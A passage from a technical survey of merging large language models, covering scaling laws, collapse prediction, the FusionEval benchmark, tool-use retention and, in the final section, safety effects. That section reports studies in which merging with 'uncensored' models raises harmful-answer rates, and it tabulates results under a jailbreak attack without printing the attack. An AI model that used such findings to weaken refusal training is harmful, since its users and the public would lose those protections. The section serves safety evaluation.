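The team also tested the merged models on four kinds of task that none of the specialists had seen, such as completing sentences, and divided their scores by the base model's. From these results, the paper claims that large merged models can generalize better than a model trained on all the tasks together. With eight instruction-tuned specialists of 64 billion weights each, the model merged by task arithmetic scored 9% above the base model, while the jointly trained model scored 5% above it.

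Merging clearly beat joint training only at that size. The two tied at 24 billion weights, and joint training was ahead at 1 and 8 billion. With plain PaLM-2 at 64 billion, joint training scored 72% above the base model and merging scored 35% above it. A developer who can train on all the data together would therefore give up some performance on seen tasks by merging, in return for a small and uncertain gain on other tasks.

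### How the gain shrinks with each added model

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, turned the effects of size and number into a formula. They trained nine specialists from each of seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Five of the nine domains were branches of mathematics, three were sciences and one was programming. The team built 10,866 merges and measured their loss on held-out text. If N is the number of weights and k the number of specialists, the average loss follows

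L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L∞(N) is the floor that the loss approaches as k grows, A(N) sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and b is a small correction for the first few specialists. As the base model gets larger, the floor falls and A(N) stays flat or falls. With all nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 for the base model with 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion.

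Made-up but realistic values show the shape. With a floor of 0.40, A = 0.30 and b = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Specialists merged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.455 | 0.446 | 0.432 |
| Gain from the last one added | – | 0.080 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Merging five specialists gives 86% of the improvement gained by going from one to nine, and merging six gives 91%. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured about the same in their real merges, with 85% by the fifth specialist and 90% by the sixth. Adding further specialists, however many, could lower the loss in this example by only another 0.032.

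The 1/k pattern comes from averaging. Suppose the task vectors are random draws around a common mean. The average of k draws then has 1/k the variance of a single draw. Near the base model, the loss is roughly a parabola, so the expected extra loss is half the curvature times the variance of the average. For example, with a single weight, a curvature of 2 and a single-draw variance of 0.3, the expected extra loss is 0.30 for one specialist, 0.15 for two and 0.10 for three.

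This is compatible with Google's finding that adding specialists to a merge mostly made it worse. Google scored each merge only on the tasks of the specialists in it, while Wang, Gu and colleagues scored every merge on all nine domains, so a lone algebra specialist was also tested on predicting text about chemistry and code. Adding specialists covers more of the test, even if each one loses some of its own skill. The formula therefore doesn't predict how much of the algebra specialist's ability will survive. Cai and colleagues looked at that more directly by adding specialists one at a time.

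The formula is still useful for planning, because Wang, Gu and colleagues could use merges of one, two and four specialists to predict the whole curve. But the formula predicts average loss, not benchmark scores, which on two Llama models rose quickly up to about three specialists and then flattened. The team also reports that merging comes close to joint training with negligible GPU-hours, which can only be true if the count excludes training the nine specialists.

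### Arguments for a ceiling

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, try to prove that there is a limit to how many models one can usefully merge. Their specialists use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. They assume that the changes in each specialist follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance σ², and that every pair of specialists has the same correlation ρ. The average of n specialists then has the variance

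σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

which approaches σ²ρ as n grows. Each new specialist removes less variance than the one before, and Wang, Xu and colleagues infer that performance levels off too. If every specialist has to remove at least Δ to be worth adding, they show that n can be at most σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ. For σ² = 1, ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.01, this allows 80 specialists. The bound is very loose, because the variance formula itself shows that the tenth specialist already removes less than 0.01.

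The step from variance to performance is the weak one. Under these assumptions the variance measures how large the merged changes are, so a falling variance may mean that noise cancels out or that the specialists' skills fade. If ρ is zero, averaging very many specialists just gives back the base model. Wang, Xu and colleagues recommend merging specialists with a low correlation. In their tests a physics and a chemistry specialist did combine slightly better than two physics specialists, but the formula by itself doesn't explain why.

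They also argue from geometry. Consider the region of all weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Its Gaussian width measures how far it extends, on average, in a random direction. If each of M specialists opens up one new direction and λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along direction i, the width is about

√( 2ε · (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_M) )

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that each specialist adds less width than the last because the square root flattens, but this needs a further assumption about how fast the terms 1/λ grow. If the terms are equal, the conclusion holds, and the width grows in the proportions 1, 1.41, 1.73. If the terms are 1, 3 and 5, their running totals are 1, 4 and 9, and the width grows steadily as 1, 2, 3. The paper does describe later specialists as moving into directions of lower curvature, which makes 1/λ larger.

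A related argument, based on redundancy, is that each specialist adds more nonzero changes, and too many changes push the merged model out of the low-loss region, so performance falls instead of leveling off. The limit depends on the size of the region and the distance to it.

The experiments are better evidence that performance levels off as more models are merged than that it falls. Wang, Xu and colleagues merged two to ten LoRA specialists of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using two methods that search for good combinations. With GENOME, the score on common-sense questions was 64.5 for two specialists, 70.4 for four, 71.1 for six and 69.9 for ten. The drop from six to ten is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. With the other method, Model Swarms, scores for recognizing emotions in dialogue kept rising up to ten specialists.

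In another series they added finance and medicine models to a merge of physics, chemistry and biology models, but tested only the three sciences, so the added models had little chance to help. The published version by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) extends the tests from 12 benchmarks to 19. Most merges probably reach a point where adding models stops helping, but these arguments don't establish that it comes at any particular number of models.

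### Merging whatever is on the shelf

In most of these experiments, one team had trained all the specialists in the same way and for clearly separate domains, whereas models on a public site overlap, contradict each other and vary in quality. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four models (two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3) with three to eight billion weights. They merged random selections of these versions and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. They mainly asked whether a merge beats the base model, not whether it keeps the special skills of the models merged.

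Only a quarter of the public versions beat their base model on these benchmarks, and on average they scored 1.1 points below it. Merging several of them by task arithmetic still helped. About half of the merges of two models beat the base model, as did 88% of the merges of four and all merges of six or more. The average gain was small, reaching 1.0 points when all twelve were merged.

These accuracy gains closely follow the 1/k pattern, although the scaling law describes loss. The average changes for one and two models, −1.11 and −0.02 points, fit the formula 1.07 − 2.18/k. It predicts gains of 0.53 points for four models, 0.71 for six and 0.89 for twelve, and the measured gains were 0.50, 0.74 and 1.02. This is probably because each public fine-tuning run does some random damage to general ability, and averaging removes most of that damage and leaves a small common improvement.

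No other basic method did as well. TIES beat the base model in most cases but gained less than 0.2 points on average. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, two recent methods that rework the main directions in each weight matrix, got worse as the number of models grew and ended 2.4 and 5.4 points below the base model. They also moved the weights much further from those of the base model. The TIES result partly reflects a cautious setting. Hitit and colleagues compared settings beforehand and chose λ = 0.1 for TIES and λ = 1 for task arithmetic, so their TIES merges stayed very close to the base model.

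Hitit and colleagues also claim that, for three of the four base models, merging four or more fine-tuned versions with task arithmetic beats the best single version. This is doubtful, because in their table 75% of the single Qwen3-4B versions outscore the reference model that was supposed to be the best. For Llama 3.1 8B, the merges scored lower than even the reference model, so that negative result still holds.

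### Predicting a collapse

Averages over many merges hide the ones that fail completely. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, looked for a warning sign that a developer can compute from the weights before merging. Their predictor measures how much the specialists disagree. For each weight, it takes the variance of the specialists' changes. At weight 1 in the earlier example, A's change was 0.4 and B's −0.2. Both lie 0.3 from their mean, so the variance is 0.09. If V is the average of these variances over the merged weights, the score is

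score = c · √(V / K)

where K is the number of specialists and c is a factor by which the merge multiplies the averaged task vector. Dividing by K reflects the hope that independent errors partly cancel. Lee and colleagues first scale all task vectors down to the length of the shortest. The whole calculation takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with seven billion weights. They expect a collapse if the score is above 0.0019.

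For two specialist models and the default c = 0.5, that threshold is reached when their changes to a typical weight differ by about 0.011. This fits well with the limits of DARE, since ordinary fine-tuning changes weights by much less than that and continued pre-training can change them by more.

Lee and colleagues applied the score to 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning the merged model fell more than ten points below its base model or lost the ability to predict ordinary text. The other fifteen stayed within about a point of the base model or improved on it. The score was above the threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones.

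They had also fixed the threshold and predicted the outcomes of fourteen merges before testing them, and twelve predictions were correct. Predicting "harmless" every time would have been correct for nine. Both errors were of the more serious kind, destructive merges predicted to be harmless. A merge of a mathematics and a finance specialist scored 37.0, compared with 68.1 for the base model, and a merge of Qwen2.5-Coder with its own instruction-tuned version fell to 39.3.

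The Coder failure suggests that the score misses a risk. Two models that have moved in the same direction from the base model hardly disagree, so their score is low however far they have moved. But a merge that goes only part of the way from the base model to Coder may still land on a loss barrier between the two.

Lee and colleagues also continued the pre-training of two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web text and one on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Further training at five times that rate improved both specialists in their own domains but pushed the pair past the threshold, and the merge lost 20 points, as predicted. Better specialists can therefore make a worse merge, so someone who plans to merge them could track the score during training.

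The evidence comes from few independent failures. Four of the five merges above the threshold contain a Qwen2.5 coding model, and the fifth is the pair the team built itself. The average squared size of the changes, a simpler measure, separated destructive from harmless merges almost as well as disagreement did. Measures of sign conflict, the problem that TIES addresses, were lower for destructive merges than for harmless ones. Song and Zheng report that the properties that predict a successful merge differ considerably between methods, so a threshold found for plain averages may not work for other formulas.

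Lee and colleagues' repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors, removes the small changes and shrinks the rest. On a merge of mathematics and coding specialists with seven billion weights, plain averaging scored 49.5 over six tests, PRISM 67.8 and the unmerged base model 68.0. PRISM kept only 0.1% of the changes. Keeping them all and shrinking the plain average to the same length as PRISM's merged vector did as well on these tests, at 68.1.

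So PRISM mostly prevents the damage by hardly changing the base model. It raised the base model's score on one coding test from 62.8 to 65.9, but on competition mathematics it reached 30.2, while the mathematics specialist scored 53.6. For a developer who wants the specialists' skills, PRISM's warning is probably more useful than its repair.

### Merging in place of repeated retraining

A merge that doesn't collapse can still lose too much accuracy for the compute it saves. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for both. In its system, a small memory model learns the content of a collection of documents, and a separate, unchanged language model queries it to answer the user. When new documents are added, the memory model has to learn them without losing the old ones. The safe solution is to retrain it on everything, but it takes less compute to train a new memory model on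 the new documents alone and merge it with the others.

Training on one dataset took about 24 GPU-hours, and the cost grows in proportion to the amount of data. For ten datasets that arrive one after another, the two approaches cost

train separately and merge: 24 × 10 = 240 GPU-hours

retrain at every arrival: 24 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 24 × 55 = 1,320 GPU-hours

Merging is 5.5 times cheaper on this count. (Quek and colleagues give the unit as "8×H100 GPU-hours", which may mean hours on a machine with eight processors. All the figures would then be eight times larger, but the ratio would be the same.)

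The saving depends on the training schedule. If all ten datasets are available at the start, joint training also takes 24 × 10 = 240 GPU-hours, and merging saves nothing. If the developer retrains only after the fifth and tenth datasets arrive, the total is 24 × (5 + 10) = 360 GPU-hours. Merging then uses only a third less compute, although retraining this rarely delays the model's training on new documents.

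However, merging can greatly reduce accuracy. Quek and colleagues split a set of long stories and film scripts in two, trained a memory model with 14 billion weights on each half, and compared the merge with a model trained on both halves. With Qwen2.5-32B querying the memory model, accuracy fell from 26.9% to 15.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, it fell from 53.6% to 34.5%. The merge gave over a third fewer correct answers in both cases, even with the best of 14 merge settings. The worst setting reached only 7.9% with Qwen.

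Quek and colleagues argue that the merged model still beats every system that searches the documents directly, which is true with Gemini but not with Qwen. The best such system scored 26.6% with Gemini, below the merged model, and 21.4% with Qwen, well above it.

This test merged only two memory models, which used 48 GPU-hours instead of 72, a saving of a third. The GPU-hour figures for ten datasets are extrapolated, with no matching measurement of accuracy. A merge of ten memory models would have to store ten different bodies of facts in one set of weights, and Google's specialists trained from plain PaLM-2 lost much more performance in merges of eight than in merges of two.

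## Fusion methods timed and scored on the same specialists: FusionEval

The MEMO experiment measured both the saving and the loss, but only for pairs of models. FusionEval, the October 2026 benchmark behind the tool-use example in the first section, measures both for nine merging methods and two forms of distillation. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned five specialists from each of three base models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The specialists cover mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. None of the base models had been instruction-tuned first, and Google's results with PaLM-2 suggest that this makes merging harder than starting from instruction-tuned models.

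Eight public tests cover the five domains. Mathematics, code and instruction following have two tests each, and science and tool use have one each. The mathematics tests are two years of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. Cai and colleagues report the average retention over the eight tests and the retention on the worst one. They also recorded each method's running time and peak graphics memory use.

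Most of the merging formulas appear above. DELLA resembles DARE but drops small changes more often than large ones. The version of Localize-and-Stitch used here keeps the largest 40% of each specialist's changes and averages them where they overlap. Fisher merging and RegMean need more explanation.

### Fisher merging and RegMean

Fisher merging gives a specialist more say over the weights that matter most to its outputs. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, compute each merged weight as

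merged weight = (F₁θ₁ + … + Fₙθₙ) / (F₁ + … + Fₙ)

where θᵢ is the value of that weight in specialist i and Fᵢ is its Fisher information. To estimate Fᵢ, they run the specialist on examples from its training data and measure how fast the log-probability of its own outputs changes as the weight changes. Fᵢ is the average square of that rate.

The formula gives the merged weight that changes the specialists' outputs least. Moving a weight by a small amount δ shifts a specialist's output probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½Fδ². The total over all specialists is ½ · Σ Fᵢ(θ − θᵢ)², which the weighted average minimizes. Take weight 1 in the earlier example, which A's training raised by 0.4 and B's lowered by 0.2. If F is 1 for A and 9 for B, the merged change is (1 × 0.4 − 9 × 0.2) / 10 = −0.14, which is close to B's change, whereas TIES kept A's.

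Ordinary Fisher merging treats each weight separately. The full calculation would need a value for every pair of weights, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ values for a model with four billion weights. Even the simple version takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids that computation by reusing the squared gradients that common training programs already accumulate. The resulting merges were considerably better than ordinary Fisher merges, though they could be worse if the specialists' training had stopped early. The shortcut can't be used on a downloaded model that comes without those accumulated values.

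RegMean, from Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, tries to match outputs layer by layer. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs by a matrix. Let Wᵢ be that matrix in specialist i, and let Xᵢ hold the inputs that reach the layer when the specialist processes its own data, with one row per token. The merged matrix W should make XᵢW as close as possible to XᵢWᵢ for all specialists. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

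W = (G₁ + … + Gₙ)⁻¹ · (G₁W₁ + … + GₙWₙ), where Gᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with weights (3, 1) in specialist A and (5, 2) in specialist B. If A's data activates only the first input and B's only the second, RegMean gives (3, 2), which reproduces each specialist's output exactly on its own data. Plain averaging gives (4, 1.5), which is wrong for both.

Real inputs overlap, so the fit is a compromise. Jin and colleagues also found that the exact formula sometimes produced a broken model, which they fixed by shrinking the off-diagonal entries of each G. Another weakness is that the calculation uses inputs from the separate specialists. Merging also changes the earlier layers, so later layers receive different inputs from those used in the calculation.

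RegMean needs no gradients, but the G matrices are large. According to the configuration file that Qwen publishes, Qwen3-8B has 36 blocks of layers, and the widest linear layer in each turns 12,288 inputs into 4,096 outputs. The sizes for one such layer are

G: 12,288 × 12,288 × 4 bytes = 604 MB per specialist

the layer's own weights: 12,288 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 101 MB

Five specialists need 3 GB of G matrices for this one layer. Over all 36 blocks, the wide layers alone need about 22 GB per specialist, more than the whole model's 16 GB. A program can keep these matrices on disk, but it still has to run every specialist on sample data first. Plain averaging needs only a few tensors in memory at a time. Fisher merging also needs gradients, and *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found its peak memory comparable to that of full fine-tuning. Peak memory also differs among methods that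 use no data. On Qwen3-4B, DELLA peaked at 26.5 GiB and TIES at 16.7 GiB.

### Results on the Qwen models

The table lists each method's average retention, worst retention and tool-use test score. Both forms of distillation start from the mixed-data student, a single model that Cai and colleagues trained on 70% of the data from all five domains.

| Method | 4B average | 4B worst | 4B tool use | 8B average | 8B worst | 8B tool use |
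|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 1 | 1 | 66.0 | 1 | 1 | 67.5 |
| Plain averaging | 0.663 | 0.512 | 33.8 | 0.778 | 0.505 | 34.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.908 | 0.472 | 31.1 | 0.961 | 0.466 | 31.5 |
| TIES | 0.819 | 0.454 | 30.0 | 0.940 | 0.515 | 34.8 |
| DARE | 0.890 | 0.464 | 30.6 | 0.941 | 0.471 | 31.8 |
| DELLA | 0.880 | 0.471 | 31.1 | 0.990 | 0.561 | 37.8 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 0.894 | 0.478 | 31.5 | 0.977 | 0.580 | 39.1 |
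| Fisher merging | 0.729 | 0.542 | 45.1 | 0.677 | 0.442 | 29.8 |
| RegMean | 0.690 | 0.460 | 30.4 | 0.746 | 0.471 | 31.8 |
| Mixed-data student | 0.741 | 0.596 | 63.7 | 0.773 | 0.590 | 63.1 |
| Off-policy distillation | 0.784 | 0.649 | 63.7 | 0.826 | 0.615 | 65.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.899 | 0.708 | 66.1 | 0.955 | 0.859 | 66.9 |

On Qwen3-4B, task arithmetic had the best average and took 0.62 minutes. On-policy distillation, in which the five specialists score text that the student writes, had almost the same average and a much better score on its worst test. It took 10.2 hours on 16 GPUs, or 163 GPU-hours, roughly 16,000 times as much processor time as task arithmetic. On Qwen3-8B, distillation took 12.8 hours, or 205 GPU-hours. Three merging methods had a higher average than distillation on that model, but none of them retained more than 58% on its worst test, while distillation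 retained 86%.

The averages look good because tool use is only one of the eight tests. A merge that matched the specialists on the other seven and gained no skill at tool use would still average about 0.93.

Merging preserved much of the rest. DELLA's merge of the 8B specialists beat the matching specialist on all five tests of mathematics, code and science. The specialists in these domains had all trained on long written-out reasoning, so their weight changes probably support one another. For instance, the Qwen3-4B code specialist scored 46.5 on the 2024 AIME problems without fine-tuning on mathematics, while the instruction-following specialist scored 16.7.

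Fisher merging and RegMean did poorly for methods that use data, probably in part because both still compute a kind of average. Task arithmetic used λ = 0.3 with five specialists, which makes the merged change 1.5 times the average change. Plain averaging, which lacks this scaling, also had low average retention.

The Llama-3.2-3B results are far worse. Cai and colleagues tried five merging formulas, plus task arithmetic with a repair step, and every merge scored below the matching specialist on all eight tests. DELLA had the highest average retention, 0.568, but its worst retention was 0.114. On tool use, the merges scored between 7.1 and 15.7, while the specialist scored 62.6.

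The Llama specialists share much less ability than the Qwen ones. The Llama code specialist scored 2.2 on the 2024 AIME problems, so it contributed almost no mathematical ability to the merge. This suggests that some of the high retention on Qwen comes from reasoning ability that the base models already had or that several specialists acquired. Cai and colleagues do not report scores for the base models, so it is hard to say how much.

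### Reading the tool-use score

Specialists with no training in tools score almost as high as 31.1, as the first section showed, although that is about half of the tool specialist's 66.0. The make-up of the test helps to explain this. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) includes the ability to abstain among the skills it measures. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) describes the irrelevance questions, in which none of the available functions fits the request and the model must not call any. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* lists 240 + 882 = 1,122 such questions out of 4,441, so a model that never produces a valid call could still score about 25%.

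This probably accounts for most of the 29.7, though not all of it. The Llama specialists without tool training scored between 4.1 and 21.0, so they must have failed many of the irrelevance questions as well.

When the other specialists are used in place of the base model, Localize-and-Stitch recovered about a quarter of the tool-use gain on Qwen3-8B, and task arithmetic about 5%. Fisher merging recovered about 42% on Qwen3-4B and nothing on Qwen3-8B. Another Fisher setting on Qwen3-4B scored 57.9, a recovery of 78%. But of the four Fisher settings compared on the short test for choosing among candidates, the three with better tool use all did worse than the fourth on mathematics and code.

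Cai and colleagues looked for a cause in the weights but found none. In the task-arithmetic merge, about 32% of the tool-use specialist's changes, weighted by size, ended up with the opposite sign. A TIES merge reduced this to 29% but did not improve tool use. The length and direction of the merged changes did not reliably predict the score either.

Some failures were only formatting errors. Cai and colleagues compared three Fisher merges on two questions, one about a triangle with sides 5, 4 and 3 and one about the highest common factor of 36 and 24. The weakest merge named the right function and arguments both times. On the triangle question, it then discussed how to format the call but never made one. On the other, it worked out the answer, 12, but put the call inside the wrong tag, so the testing program treated it as ordinary text. Two questions can't show how common this is, but it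 would explain how a merge can lose nearly all of its score at once, since a call with one wrong tag gets no credit.

Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, give better evidence that a lost ability to call tools can still be in the weights. They studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% on part of the same tool-use test, but the prover scored close to zero. Blending the two models in steps of 10% brought tool calls back only as theorem proving got worse. Fine-tuning the prover on 100 examples of searching a mathematics library restored its tool-use score to 83.8%, although none of the examples used the kinds of function in the test.

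That took only 100 examples, but Chung and colleagues went through them 128 times, which is 12,800 examples' worth of computation, and used 32 graphics processors. Their problem was also easier than FusionEval's, because Qwen3-32B already had the ability before specialization, whereas Cai and colleagues' merged models get most of their ability from a reduced share of one specialist's changes. Still, a short round of similar training would be an obvious thing to try on the merged models.

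Merging can preserve tool use. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a coding, a tool-use and a memory specialist. Other teams had trained these by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. All three came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which can already call tools. On 200 questions that require several different functions at once, the starting model scored 55.0 and the tool-use specialist 89.0. Task arithmetic scored 69.5, recovering 43% of the specialist's gain, and DARE with task arithmetic scored 89.5, recovering all of it.

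Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to dilution. Training had noticeably changed only 3.2% of the coding specialist's weights but 46.2% of the tool-use specialist's, which means many of the changes were in only one specialist. Their method, RAM, averages each change over only the specialists that made it, so the others don't dilute it. RAM scored 91.5 on the same questions, only two points above DARE. They also report that a variant beat the tool-use specialist by 70.8 to 58.3 on another group of questions, but EvalScope lists only 24 questions in that group, so the difference is 17 correct answers against 14.

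The instruction-tuned starting model is probably at least as important here as the merging formula, because the merged model does not have to learn the format of a call from one specialist while four others move its weights in different directions.

### The student's head start

With Qwen3-4B, the distilled model scores 35 points higher than task arithmetic on tool use, but this overstates the benefit of distillation because almost all of the gap comes from ordinary training on mixed data. Before distillation, the student had already trained on roughly 880,000 examples from all five domains and scored 63.7 on tool use. Distillation raised that score by only 2.4 points.

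On-policy distillation raised average retention on Qwen3-4B from 0.741 to 0.899, with gains in mathematics, code, science and instruction following. Off-policy distillation reached 0.784 and took longer, at 16.1 hours. The reported hours for both methods exclude the student's original training. They cover every training step in the recorded run, although the on-policy model that Cai and colleagues selected came from step 30 of a planned 50.

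A developer who has only the finished specialists, and not their data, cannot train the student. FusionEval doesn't test on-policy distillation starting from a merged model, which is the comparison that would matter most to such a developer. Cai and colleagues do suggest combining distillation with merging.

### Adding one specialist at a time

Specialists often become available one after another. Cai and colleagues tested this case on Qwen3-4B. They started with the instruction-following specialist, then added mathematics, science, code and tool use in that order, without keeping the earlier specialists.

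| Method | Average retention before adding tool use | After adding tool use | Merging all five at once | Final tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.744 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 30.0 |
| TIES | 0.396 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 50.7 |
| DELLA | 0.858 | 0.776 | 0.880 | 30.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 30.9 |

Averaging in steps gives the last specialist added the most weight. Each step takes half of the current model and half of the new specialist, so the final weights are half tool-use specialist, a quarter code, an eighth science and a sixteenth each of the other two. Even so, the model scored only 30.0 on tool use. Adding the tool-use specialist also lowered its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems from 53.3 to 25.8.

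Task arithmetic is a useful check on the whole benchmark because, by the formula, adding 0.3 times each task vector gives the same model whether it is done in five steps or one. Yet the two merges differ by 0.024 in average retention and by more than six points in science (45.1 and 51.4), probably because of rounding the weights after each step and randomness in the answers. On Qwen3-4B, task arithmetic, Localize-and-Stitch, DARE and DELLA are all within 0.028 of one another in average retention, so their order in the main table means little.

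Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, get much better results from adding specialists in sequence, but they train the merge. For each weight, they learn a number g between 0 and 1 that sets how far to move from the current model towards the new specialist:

merged weight = current weight + g · (specialist's weight − current weight)

A trial version of the merged model carries out tasks in a simulated setting, such as a shop or household. The new specialist scores its actions on the new task, and the previous merged model scores them on the old ones. Training then adjusts g to bring the trial model closer to the specialist, while limiting how far it drifts on each old task. Action tokens count separately from the surrounding reasoning, so that a few important tokens aren't outweighed by many ordinary ones.

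After four specialists (web shopping, tool use, search and household tasks) had been merged, the model succeeded 62.8% of the time on average, almost 22 percentage points above the best other merging method. The method is closer to on-policy distillation than to task arithmetic because it trains as many values of g as there are weights. It also needs working environments for every task, including the old ones.

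### Repairing a finished merge

Two repairs take less compute and leave most of the merged model unchanged. FeatCal goes through the layers in order and solves for small corrections that bring the merged model's internal signals closer to the specialists'. Surgery trains small extra modules for the same purpose. Cai and colleagues gave FeatCal 128 examples from each domain and trained most of the Surgery modules for 250 steps.

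Neither FeatCal nor Surgery improved tool use much when applied after task arithmetic. On Qwen3-4B, both slightly lowered the average. On Qwen3-8B, FeatCal left the retention figures practically unchanged, while Surgery raised worst retention by 0.042 but lowered the average by 0.068. FeatCal helped more when the starting merge was weaker. Applied to the plain average of the 8B specialists, it raised average retention from 0.778 to 0.865, but tool use fell from 34.1 to 30.2, the level of specialists with no tool training. On Llama, it raised tool use from 8.9 to 14.9, still below the mathematics specialist's 21.0.

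These repairs match signals averaged over many tokens, so even a close match may not fix one wrong tag at the start of a call.

### MergeBench and the cost of choosing settings

MergeBench (He et al., 2025) is the closest earlier benchmark. It has 40 specialists in instruction following, mathematics, coding, safety and multilingual understanding, built from eight Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights. It doesn't cover tool use, and retention appears much higher. Averaged over all eight starting models, retention ranges from 83.0% for Fisher merging to 89.7% for a version of Localize-and-Stitch that uses training data.

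Instruction tuning again made a large difference. Plain averaging retained 57.0% with the Llama-3.2-3B base model and 94.4% with its instruction-tuned version. RegMean retained 80.7% with the base model, far more than plain averaging, but the two methods were close on FusionEval's Qwen specialists. A method's rank on one set of specialists therefore does not reliably predict its rank on another.

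MergeBench chooses settings better than FusionEval does, because it tunes them on separate substitute tasks, such as general science questions in place of the mathematics tests. FusionEval used all 60 AIME problems both to choose settings and to calculate the final scores, so its mathematics results may be somewhat too high. Its tool-use results are more reliable, because only 51 of the 4,441 questions were used to choose settings. No science questions were used for this, so a setting that lowered science scores could still be chosen.

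He and colleagues also timed the testing of candidates, which FusionEval leaves out of its estimate for the search, and found that it can take most of the total running time. TIES and DARE took longest because each had 30 combinations of settings to test, while plain averaging had none. He and colleagues recommend trying plain averaging first, then task arithmetic or data-free Localize-and-Stitch if there is data for testing the candidates.

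Training several specialists takes about as much compute as training one model on all the tasks, so FusionEval does not claim that merging saves on training. In its experiments, the jointly trained models were generally better at the tasks. The merged models kept more of the base model's other knowledge, probably because using small coefficients and dropping some changes leaves the weights closer to the base model's.

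## What merging does to safety training and text quality

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or weapon-making. Papers on merging usually call these models "aligned". Refusals depend on the same weights as every other ability, so a merge can weaken them. None of FusionEval's eight tests would detect this.

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) showed that merging aligned models with a poorly aligned one can make the result unsafe, because the usual merging formulas pass on bad behavior along with skills. To measure safety, Hammoud and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of harmful requests and had Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, classify the answers.

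Their remedy is to treat refusal as another skill the merged model should keep. Some merging methods use sample data to choose the merge weights, normally examples from the specialists' domains. Hammoud and colleagues added generated safety examples to that data. Suppose a merge weight of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.50 on the domain examples and 0.40 on the safety examples, while a weight of 0.5 gives 0.55 and 0.20. The 0.8 weight has the lower domain loss, but 0.5 is the better choice when the two losses are added, with a total of 0.75 instead of 0.90. Hammoud and colleagues report merged models that did well on both domain tasks and safety, although the weights have to be chosen again for every merge.

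### Tests on newer models

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested how much the damage depends on the models involved. They merged each of three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) with either a mathematics specialist or a public "uncensored" version, whose makers had removed its refusals. Using four merging formulas and five coefficients for each pair, they produced 120 merged models and gave each one 400 harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers marked it unsafe.

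Before merging, Qwen gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests and Llama to 17%. Adding more of the uncensored model raised these rates steadily, to 61% and 54%. Adding the mathematics specialist instead lowered them to as little as 9% and 7%, but Ma and colleagues traced most of that drop to the way the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral's rate started at 48% and rose to between 51% and 65% with either addition. So harmless mathematics training may reduce refusals when the original model's safety training is weak, though Mistral is the only such model in the comparison.

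The formula hardly mattered, since all four gave rates within 3.5 percentage points of one another. This makes sense, because TIES and DARE select changes by size, sign or chance, and none of these distinguishes useful changes from harmful ones.

Merging can also dilute safety training, even without a bad specialist. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell and settled near the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat. The paper argues that merging adds no new risk because any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. This is a fair point about misuse, but a mixture's behavior isn't guaranteed to lie between that of its two sources. A company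 offering a chatbot will also compare the mixture with the instruction-tuned model it would otherwise use.

### Plain requests and deliberate attacks

A fixed list of requests shows how a model responds to people who ask plainly. Some users will try harder to get a harmful answer, so Ma and colleagues also ran a known attack on 50 of the requests, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6.

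| Model | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmerged | 24 | 48 |
| with mathematics | 10 | 28 |
| with uncensored version | 52 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmerged | 20 | 22 |
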